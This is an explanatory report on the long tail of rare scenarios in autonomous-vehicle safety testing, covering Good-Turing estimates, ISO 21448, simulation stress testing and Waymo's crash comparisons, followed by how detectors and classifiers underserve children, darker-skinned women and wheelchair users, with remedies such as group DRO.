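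*Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* tests the Good-Turing formula on five samples of 100 random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. Each sample contained between 92 and 98 different numbers, so the true chance that the next number would be new was between 90% and 91%. The formula's estimates ranged from 84% to 96%. Ohannessian and Dahleh (2010) found that the method works particularly well for heavy-tailed distributions, in which rare types together make up a large share of events. Traffic situations may well follow such a distribution.

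The formula also assumes that events are independent, but in traffic, odd events can come in groups, as when three Waymo cars entered the same freeway closure. Counting those as three events means the closure is no longer a type seen once, so the estimate falls even though the log contains no more types of event. The estimate also depends on how finely the events are sorted, since all freeway closures could be one type or each arrangement of cones could be its own. A log of odd events contains only what a person or system noticed, so it may omit confident errors that did no harm.

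Researchers have nonetheless applied similar ideas to driving data. In a thesis for StreetWise, a project that collects traffic scenarios, Celin used estimators from biology to work out how many classes of scenario an automated vehicle may have to handle. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) point out in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that a new type of scenario can always occur in the real world. A developer can therefore estimate how complete a collection of scenarios is, but can't complete it.

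### Why fixing one surprise at a time may stall

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two imaginary cases to show why the number of kinds of surprise matters. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix every kind they see. The rows about kinds seen once follow from his figures.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Long tail |
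|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Good-Turing chance that the next surprise is new | Almost 0% | About 99% |
| Miles between surprises after all the repairs | Almost no surprises left | 1.01 million |

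The two cars have equally bad records during the test, but afterwards one is nearly free of surprises and the other is only 1% better, despite about 1,000 repairs. The developers could tell which case they were in by counting the types of surprise seen once. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a long tail could prevent a "drive/fail/fix" process from ever reaching acceptable safety. In his view, a car also has to detect that it is facing a surprise and stay safe while uncertain. The results for out-of-distribution detectors suggest that this is difficult.

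The example assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. If each repair also covered 20 related kinds that nobody had seen, the 1,000 repairs would remove about 21% of all kinds, and surprises would come every 1.27 million miles. If each also covered 90 related kinds, the interval would grow to about 11 million miles. Progress depends mainly on how many related kinds each repair covers, which Koopman's calculation can't determine.

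Koopman gives reasons for pessimism in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Many surprises are combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Training data will include plenty of signs, poles and people, but perhaps no examples that show this difference. Koopman also argues that retraining may fail, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to remove.

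Koopman goes too far when he attributes every mistake without an equipment defect to too little training. Uber's software in Tempe had a design rule that never assigned the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and more training examples would not have changed that rule.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Engineers call this subject "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The standard applies, for example, when a camera works but the software misreads a pedestrian. A camera that stops working is a fault, which falls under another standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas.

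| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | Area 1, such as an ordinary junction that the car handles well | Area 2, such as low sun that the developer knows can hide a vehicle |
| Unknown to the developer | Area 4, such as a strange sight that the car would happen to handle well | Area 3, such as a pickup towed backwards at an angle, before a Waymo car first hit one |

"Known" here refers to what the developer knows about the scenario, not to the model's confidence. A car can make a confident error in a scenario its developer knows well.

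The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer can move a scenario from Area 2 to Area 1 by improving the software, or can keep the car away from it by narrowing the operational design domain. A developer has to find an Area 3 scenario before fixing it. A software update can also make a known, safe scenario unsafe again while the developer still believes it is in Area 1, as happened with Waymo's cars and school buses.

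*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticises the terms in industry safety standards for emphasising specific, identified hazards and for assuming that a human supervises the vehicle. The first criticism applies less to ISO 21448, which has an area for unidentified hazards. But labelling that area doesn't show how large it is, and no search can prove that it is empty.

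### Programs that try to cause a crash

One way to search Area 3 is to have a program control the other road users, the weather or the sensor errors in a simulator and reward it for making the car fail. In a Stanford HAI article, a researcher named Corso compares this to a video game played in reverse, in which the testing program wins when the car crashes.

Such a program may find uninteresting failures. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the tester learned that dense fog disabled the car's perception and made it stop mid-drive. An engineer could have guessed that, and the result doesn't show how often such fog occurs.

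Adaptive stress testing reduces this problem by also scoring how likely each event is. It rewards the tester for a crash but penalises it for improbable events, usually by the negative logarithm of their probability. For example, one crash might require a pedestrian to hesitate (10% likely) and then step out (20% likely), while another might require a sudden sprint and a lidar failure at the same moment (0.1% each). The penalties are 3.9 and 13.8, so the search favours the first crash.

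A crash in a simulator suggests but does not prove that the real car would crash. Simulated fog, for example, may confuse a perception system more or less than real fog does. To find out, the developer has to repeat the situation with real sensors, as Thatcham did on a closed course for Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash.

### Speeding up a test without distorting it

Stress testing finds failures but doesn't show how often they would occur. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, wanted both. Their method makes dangerous behaviour by other drivers much more common in the test, then gives each resulting crash less weight to compensate:

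weight = probability of the behaviour in real traffic / its probability in the test

For example, suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 100,000 real encounters, and the test raises this to one in ten. Each crash after a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001. If 1,000 test encounters produce five such crashes, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one crash in two million real encounters. At the real cut-in rate, a tester would need about ten million encounters to see five crashes.

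Deciding which behaviour to make more common, and when, is difficult. Almost every moment of recorded driving is uneventful, so a program that learns from all of it gets very little information about danger. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe this as a general obstacle to using deep learning for vehicle safety. Feng and colleagues removed the moments that were not safety-critical before training the simulated drivers. Test vehicles then meet more rare events in less time (Michigan Engineering, 2023).

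Feng and colleagues report that their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same gain applied to fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles would fall to between 88,000 and 8.8 million.

The evidence of realism is better than for a purely simulated test, because the team ran a real automated vehicle on a highway track and an urban track. The surrounding cars were simulated and fed to the vehicle through augmented reality, so the test covers how the vehicle plans and moves, but not whether its cameras would detect a strange object. The simulated drivers learned from recordings of normal traffic. If those recordings lack some dangerous behaviour, the method can't assign it a realistic probability and may never produce it. The method is therefore better for measuring known risks than for discovering Area 3 scenarios.

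### Searching recordings

Failures in a fleet's own recordings are known to be realistic because they happened, but engineers still have to find them. They can search the logs for signs of trouble, such as hard braking, a request for remote assistance or an object whose classification keeps changing. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus problem in a similar way. Koopman's 2018 slides show failures that depended on context, such as a perception system that missed a person standing next to a light pole. A search for rare objects would miss that case, since neither people nor light poles are rare.

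Realism becomes a problem again when engineers replay a recording with new software. If the new software brakes earlier than the old, the recorded driver behind the car can't react. A simulator has to generate that reaction, and the result is only as realistic as its model of human drivers.

Waymo has released WOD-E2E (2025), a dataset for other researchers with 4,021 recorded clips, about 12 hours in all, of situations that occur with a frequency below 0.03%. Human raters judged possible paths through each scene, and a system scores well if its planned path is close to one they rated highly. The scenes are real, but the recording doesn't change in response to the system's plan, so a good score doesn't show that the system could recover from its own mistake. Situations this rare are also common by Koopman's standard, because a fleet that drives millions of miles a week would meet them constantly.

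### Generating scenes that nobody has recorded

Koopman warns in his slides that simulators and closed courses test only what somebody has thought of. World models may relax that limit. These programs learn from video and other recordings how scenes develop, and can then generate new scenes. In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator called the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's path or the road layout, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado and an elephant.

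A generated elephant is useful only if it affects the software much as a real one would. The chains that Waymo's cars hit would be a good test of this. If lidar beams would miss most of a real chain but the generator draws every link, the simulated car will stop in time and the fault will go undetected. Generated scenes can also cause false failures, as the unnatural road markings did in the Stable Diffusion tests described earlier.

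A simulator would be most convincing if it predicted a failure before it happened on the road, or reproduced known failures without adjustment. A weaker check is to start from real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software avoids many typical human mistakes. The test can't reveal new kinds of crash that an automated system might introduce, because it only included crashes that human drivers had already had.

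Waymo announced its world model two months before its cars began entering closed freeway lanes, so having such a simulator did not remove the danger. This is not strong evidence against the simulator, because Waymo may not have tested those closures in it, and the public would not see the failures it helped to prevent.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo compares crash rates over its 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 with those of human drivers in the same areas. Each rate is the number of vehicles in crashes of a given type per million miles.

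| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The percentages in the first row imply that Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small count, but chance can't explain the gap, because even at the top of the usual 95% range for that count, Waymo's rate would be about 85% lower than the human rate.

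The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, and Waymo's software has less influence over a driver who hits its car from behind.

The latest peer-reviewed results cover 56.7 million miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) sorted crashes into 11 types and compared them with police records. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than the human benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo uses the same methods for its newer figures.

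Those methods try to make Waymo's crash figures comparable with those for human drivers. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, with more weight on the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo raises the human figure for injuries to allow for an estimated 32% that aren't reported to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to Waymo. Its cars sometimes travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in them, but this can't explain the similar reduction in crashes where airbags deploy.

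The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day. If Waymo can't obtain a police report in time, it lists the crash's severity as unknown, so the count of serious crashes could rise later. Waymo chose the methods and employs researchers who developed them, although it publishes the data so others can repeat the analysis.

Koopman (2024) asks which human driver should be the standard. Alcohol or drugs play a part in 28% of road deaths, a 60-year-old drives about 3.5 times as safely as a 16-year-old, and newer cars have better safety equipment. Self-driving cars that are safer than the average driver may not be safer than a sober, experienced driver in a new car. According to Waymo's summary of a study by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with the company, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.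 Limiting the comparison to newer cars made little difference, but the study did not separate out sober or experienced drivers.

Critics also question what such statistics can justify. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls a reduction in total harm only the starting point. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* includes the argument that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. The case for examining each failure is even stronger for autonomous vehicles, because pedestrians, unlike trial patients, haven't agreed to take part.

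### How a low average can hide a blind spot

A crash rate, like overall accuracy, is an average that can hide a weak region. Suppose a car has 0.01 serious crashes per million miles in 99.9% of its driving. The other 0.1% falls in a blind spot, where the car's rate is 2.1 per million, ten times the human average of 0.21. Its overall rate is 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 2.1, or about 0.012, which is still 94% below the human average.

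The crash count would probably not reveal the problem either. About 271,000 of the 271.3 million miles would fall in the blind spot, and the car would be expected to have 0.57 serious crashes there. The chance of having none is about 57%. With ten times as much driving, the expected number would rise to about six.

Waymo's software doesn't drink or look at a phone, so it can avoid many common crashes while handling a rare situation worse than most people would. The known cases of its cars entering closed freeway lanes could not have affected its published comparison with human drivers, because they caused no injuries and the comparison excludes freeways. In his 2024 slides, Koopman lists being safer than a human driver on average and dealing with specific risks as separate requirements. California's regulator acted on specific risks when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

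## Why under-represented people suffer the same errors

A model can misjudge wheelchair users or children, as it can a pickup towed backwards, because its training data includes too few examples of them. A good average score can hide these errors, and the model's confidence may give no more warning of them than it does with the pickup.

### How a rare group gets confident errors

Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all the examples:

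average penalty = Σ s_g × L_g

Here s_g is group g's share of the examples and L_g is the average penalty within that group. If a group makes up 2% of the data, lowering its average penalty by 1 lowers the overall average by only 0.02. Lowering everyone else's average penalty by about 0.02 has the same effect, so when a model can't fit both groups well, training favours the majority.

The model can also end up confident. Suppose a detector has learned from 100 low shapes on wheels, of which 98 were shopping trolleys and two were wheelchair users, and it can't tell them apart. It must then give every such shape the same probability p of being a person, and the average penalty is

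−0.02 × ln p − 0.98 × ln(1 − p)

This loss is lowest, at 0.098, when p is 2%, whereas a p of 50% gives a loss of 0.693. The trained detector therefore classifies every wheelchair user as "not a person" with 98% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated on this mix because it is right about 98 shapes in 100, but the two it gets wrong are both people.

### When more data helps

The right fix depends on why the detector can't tell the shapes apart. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's error into noise, bias and variance. They define these by imagining a model retrained many times, each time on a new sample of the same size.

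- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available features would make.
- Bias is the error that arises when the retrained models' majority answer differs from that best prediction.
- Variance is the error that arises when a single retrained model departs from the majority answer.

A group's error is the sum of the three, so the gap between two groups is

gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

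"Bias" is a statistical term here and doesn't mean prejudice. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that people commonly call noise "label bias", where the word does suggest discrimination.

For right-or-wrong answers, variance can also reduce a group's error. Suppose a clear photograph shows a wheelchair user, and 70 of 100 retrained detectors recognise a person. Noise is zero because the photograph is clear, and bias is zero because the majority is right, so the error equals the variance, 30%. If only 20 detectors recognise a person, the majority is wrong and bias is 100%. The 20% variance now comes from detectors that are right, so it is subtracted from the bias, and the error is 80%.

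| Main source of the gap | Typical cause | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | The group has few examples, or its members differ a lot | More examples of the group |
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit both groups | A more flexible model |
| Noise | The features reveal less about this group | New features or sensors |

If the camera picture is too coarse to show whether a shape is a trolley or a wheelchair, the error is noise. More pictures from the same camera won't remove it, but lidar might. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model without new information can have equal expected errors only if its predictions are worse than they could be for at least one group. Some fairness methods do this by randomising some predictions, which Chen and colleagues consider unjustifiable when a hospital scores how ill patients are.

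A developer can estimate the value of more data by training on subsets of increasing size and fitting a curve to each group's error:

error_g = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of examples from the group, α and β describe how the error falls as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. With α = 2, β = 0.5 and δ = 5%, the error is 25% at 100 examples, 15% at 400 and 7% at 10,000. More examples could then lower the error by at most two percentage points.

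Chen and colleagues studied a program that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. It missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced this gap by 40%, but curves fitted to the results suggest that about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data. The gap was widest among managers and executives, where the program missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Dividing managerial jobs into finer categories might therefore help more than adding records. However, the program's overall error rate was higher for men, so which group it served worse depends on which errors matter.

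A group's size didn't determine its error rate in their hospital data either. They predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from the doctors' and nurses' notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3.4% of the total and white patients made up 70.8%. The differences between ethnic groups were larger within some illnesses. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30%.

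Collecting more data looked most promising in the task of predicting book ratings from review text. The squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, and Chen and colleagues estimate that sampling more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the whole gap.

A developer can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data, but noise and bias are difficult to estimate for inputs as complex as photographs. The developer may therefore have to collect some data and see whether the group's error keeps falling.

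### Faces

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured such a gap in commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two public face collections, so the researchers built a more balanced one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final rating of each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to classify skin, and the researchers counted the upper three types as darker.

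| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

An unbalanced test would have hidden much of the problem. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one of the older collections. With that collection's mix of people and the error rates in the table, Microsoft's overall error rate would have been about 2.2%.

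Only IBM's program reported confidence scores. They were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. Lower scores were appropriate for these women, but the program was right about only 65.3% of them, so it was probably overconfident by at least ten percentage points on average. The scores cover right and wrong answers together, so they don't show how many errors were made with high confidence.

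The companies did not disclose their training data, so the study can't establish that a shortage of darker-skinned women in that data caused the errors. Poor photographs are an unlikely explanation. In the South African portraits, which had consistent poses and lighting, the programs still misclassified 24% to 36% of darker-skinned women but no more than 5.7% of any other group. Skin colour alone can't explain the pattern either, because Face++ did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data.

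The programs were tested in April and May 2017, so the error rates are for products more than nine years old and can't be used to judge current ones.

### Pedestrians

The evidence of a gap in pedestrian detection is much stronger for age than for skin tone. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) compared how well detectors find pedestrians with lighter and darker skin, as classified on the Fitzpatrick scale. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a policy brief for a disability rights organisation, summarises research as showing that standard detectors are more precise for pedestrians with lighter skin, even when they are unobstructed and in daylight.

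Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) did not find this in a broader test, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, which ran eight detectors on 8,311 street pictures from four collections. Two people labelled the age and gender of pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible. One collection already had labels for skin tone. A detector missed a pedestrian if none of its boxes overlapped enough with the correct one. The table gives the average share of pedestrians missed.

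| Group | All pictures | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Three detectors had a statistically significant difference by skin tone, and all three missed lighter-skinned people more often. RetinaNet, for example, missed 8.3% of lighter-skinned and 4.4% of darker-skinned pedestrians. The 2019 study covered only two detectors and one dataset, so its result may not hold for other designs. The two studies may also have measured different things, since a detector can find a person but draw the bounding box inaccurately.

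The gap between children and adults was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection. Its size at night is less certain, because the one collection taken entirely at night contains only 68 labelled children. The detectors missed women more often than men mainly at night, when the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors.

Children could be harder to detect because they are rare. They made up 2.9% of the labelled pedestrians, and the training data may have had a similar share. But Li and colleagues also found that children, like missed pedestrians in general, tend to have smaller boxes. A smaller box contains fewer pixels, and this lack of information could explain part of the gap. Comparing children with adults who look equally tall in the picture would help separate the two causes. If the gap disappeared, a sharper camera would help more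 than training on more pictures of children.

Moura attributes such failures to design decisions and rejects the idea that some people are simply harder to identify. The small boxes suggest that difficulty does play a part, but developers choose the camera, the detector and the test it must pass. The choice of detector made a large difference. Cascade R-CNN, a general-purpose detector, missed 26.6% of children, while PRNet, designed for pedestrians, missed 44.7% of adults.

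All eight detectors are public research models, and Li and colleagues tested them on single camera pictures. A driverless taxi also has lidar and captures each pedestrian in many successive frames, so its miss rates should be far lower. Finding out whether it has the same gap between children and adults would require a similar test of the whole system.

### Wheelchair users

None of those pictures carried labels for disability. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness for People* (2021) cites vehicle vision systems that can't recognise wheelchair users as a stark example of a data gap. It adds that wheelchair users may appear in the pictures unlabelled. Relabelling the existing footage could fix that problem, but collecting more would not.

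The best-known example of this problem is an anecdote. In Moura's version, a researcher tested a model with recordings of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should continue through the junction, where it would have hit her. Jutta Treviranus, a researcher in inclusive design, adds in her version that the simulated vehicle made the same error with more confidence after further training. Moura doesn't name the model or give the number of trials, so the story can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

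If nearly all the wheelchair users in the new data roll forwards, training will strengthen the rule that a wheelchair moves in the direction it faces. The model could then plausibly become more certain that a woman entering the junction backwards is moving away from it. More data on a group mainly helps the members who resemble the new examples. A broad label such as "wheelchair user" hides this, just as "hip fracture" hid the subtle fractures.

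*WheelPose* (2024) attributes the shortage of data to collection methods that are often inaccessible to people with disabilities. To address this, it generates artificial pictures of wheelchair users to train models that estimate body position. People review the generated postures because a crude simulation of disability could do harm, and the trained models are then tested on pictures of real wheelchair users.

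Moura is warier of artificial data and wants standards to prevent it from replacing better data on real people. That objection is strongest where the artificial pictures leave out the same people as the real ones, as they will if nobody thinks to generate a woman rolling backwards. But collecting real data can also harm disabled people. Moura notes that they already face excessive surveillance, and that records of a disability can expose a person to discrimination.

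### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also change how much each group counts during training. The simplest method, rebalancing, gives rare examples extra weight or shows them to the model more often. In the trolley example, giving each wheelchair user 49 times the weight would make the two groups count equally, and the penalty would then be lowest at p = 50%. The detector would no longer be confidently wrong about wheelchair users, but it would be just as unsure about every trolley, and a cautious car would slow down for all of them. When a model's features can't separate two groups, rebalancing changes which errors the model makes but doesn't add the information needed to tell the groups apart.

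Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average penalty with that of the worst-served group. It looks for the model settings θ that achieve

minimum over θ of [ maximum over g of L_g(θ) ]

Suppose training could produce any of three models, and children make up 3% of the pedestrians.

| Model | Adults' penalty | Children's penalty | Average | Average with equal weights | Worst group |
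|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Ordinary training would yield model A, rebalancing model B and group DRO model C. Compared with B, model C lowers the children's penalty by 0.08 but doubles the adults'. Technical analysis alone can't settle whether that trade-off is good.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO fails when developers simply apply it to a large network. Such a network can fit every training example, so the penalty falls to almost zero in every group, leaving no worst group to improve. The network still makes errors on new members of the rare group, perhaps because it memorised the few examples instead of learning what they have in common.

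Stopping training early, or penalizing large weights more than usual, kept the network from fitting the training data so closely. With these limits, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, and average accuracy remained high.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. For wheelchair users, somebody has to record who is disabled, which carries the risks Moura describes. Some methods, such as GEORGE, infer the groups instead, but the benefit is smaller. Another approach trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. No one has to define a group, but mislabelled examples also count as errors, so the second model may learn the wrong labels more thoroughly.

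### When abstaining widens the gap

A system that passes its low-confidence cases to a person should become more accurate on the rest. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), by Jones and colleagues, shows that some groups can see no improvement at all.

| | Other pedestrians | Wheelchair users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Right answers, with no abstaining | 900 (90%) | 50 (50%) | 950 (86%) |
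| Cases above the confidence threshold | 720 | 40 | 760 |
| Right answers above the threshold | 700 (97%) | 15 (38%) | 715 (94%) |

Overall accuracy rises from 86% to 94%, but accuracy for wheelchair users falls from 50% to 38%, because the model's errors about them are more confident than its correct answers. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this decline. Such confident errors can arise when a model relies on a spurious cue. For example, a model that has learned to recognise pedestrians by their upright outline will be most certain that a wheelchair user is not a pedestrian when the seated outline is clearest.

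The paper's analysis depends on margins, which measure how far an answer is from the point where the model would give a different one. Abstaining removes the answers with small margins, which helps a group only if those answers are wrong more often than the ones that remain.

According to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a group's accuracy before any abstaining is a strong indicator of how large the disparity will be. Abstaining can work well for models that start with equal accuracy across groups, and Jones and colleagues used group DRO to produce such models. A developer should therefore close the accuracy gap before adding the confidence threshold.

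Abstaining also has a drawback that accuracy doesn't measure. In the example, the model abstains for 60% of wheelchair users and 28% of other pedestrians. For a car, this may only mean slowing down more often. With a program that checks faces at a door, some people would regularly have to wait for a guard.

### Unfairness that is not a data gap

Models can also harm people when their labels are biased, and the remedies above assume that the labels are right. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness for People* describes systems that work badly for disabled people because past discrimination has shaped the labels. Suppose an employer rejected capable disabled applicants for years and then trained a hiring model on those decisions. The model could match the decisions perfectly for every group, with well-calibrated confidence. Testing it on similar records would not reveal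 the problem, and adding more of them would not fix it, as with the asthma rule for pneumonia patients. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in labels from their analysis.

A model may also measure something it shouldn't. The same paper mentions facial analysis in hiring, where a disability may prevent a candidate from making the same expressions as past successful candidates. More examples of that candidate's face would not make facial expression a fair test of ability.

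People can use an accurate system unequally, too. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation that found US police were more likely to stop African Americans than other people and to run face-recognition searches on them. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a program wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000, whatever their skin colour. If the police run 10,000 searches on innocent members of one group and 2,000 on innocent members of the other, they will get about ten false matches in the first and two in the second. Better training data could lower both numbers, but the ratio would stay at five to one.

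Finally, people disagree about what equal treatment requires, and some definitions conflict mathematically. Chen and colleagues cite proofs that a score can't be calibrated within every group and also have equal rates of missed cases and false alarms, unless its predictions are perfect or the outcome is equally common in all groups. The conflict follows from a formula:

false-alarm rate = (b / (1 − b)) × ((1 − v) / v) × (1 − m)

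Here b is how common the outcome is in the group, v is the share of flagged people who really have it, and m is the share of cases missed. Suppose v is 80% and m is 20% in both groups. If b is 50% in one group and 20% in the other, their false-alarm rates are 20% and 5%. Making those rates equal would require v or m to differ between the groups, and more data can't settle which difference is least unfair.

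Moura warns that driving software could consider people's health or chances of survival when a collision is unavoidable, which might put disabled people at a disadvantage. Such software could detect every wheelchair user correctly and still be designed to give their safety less weight.
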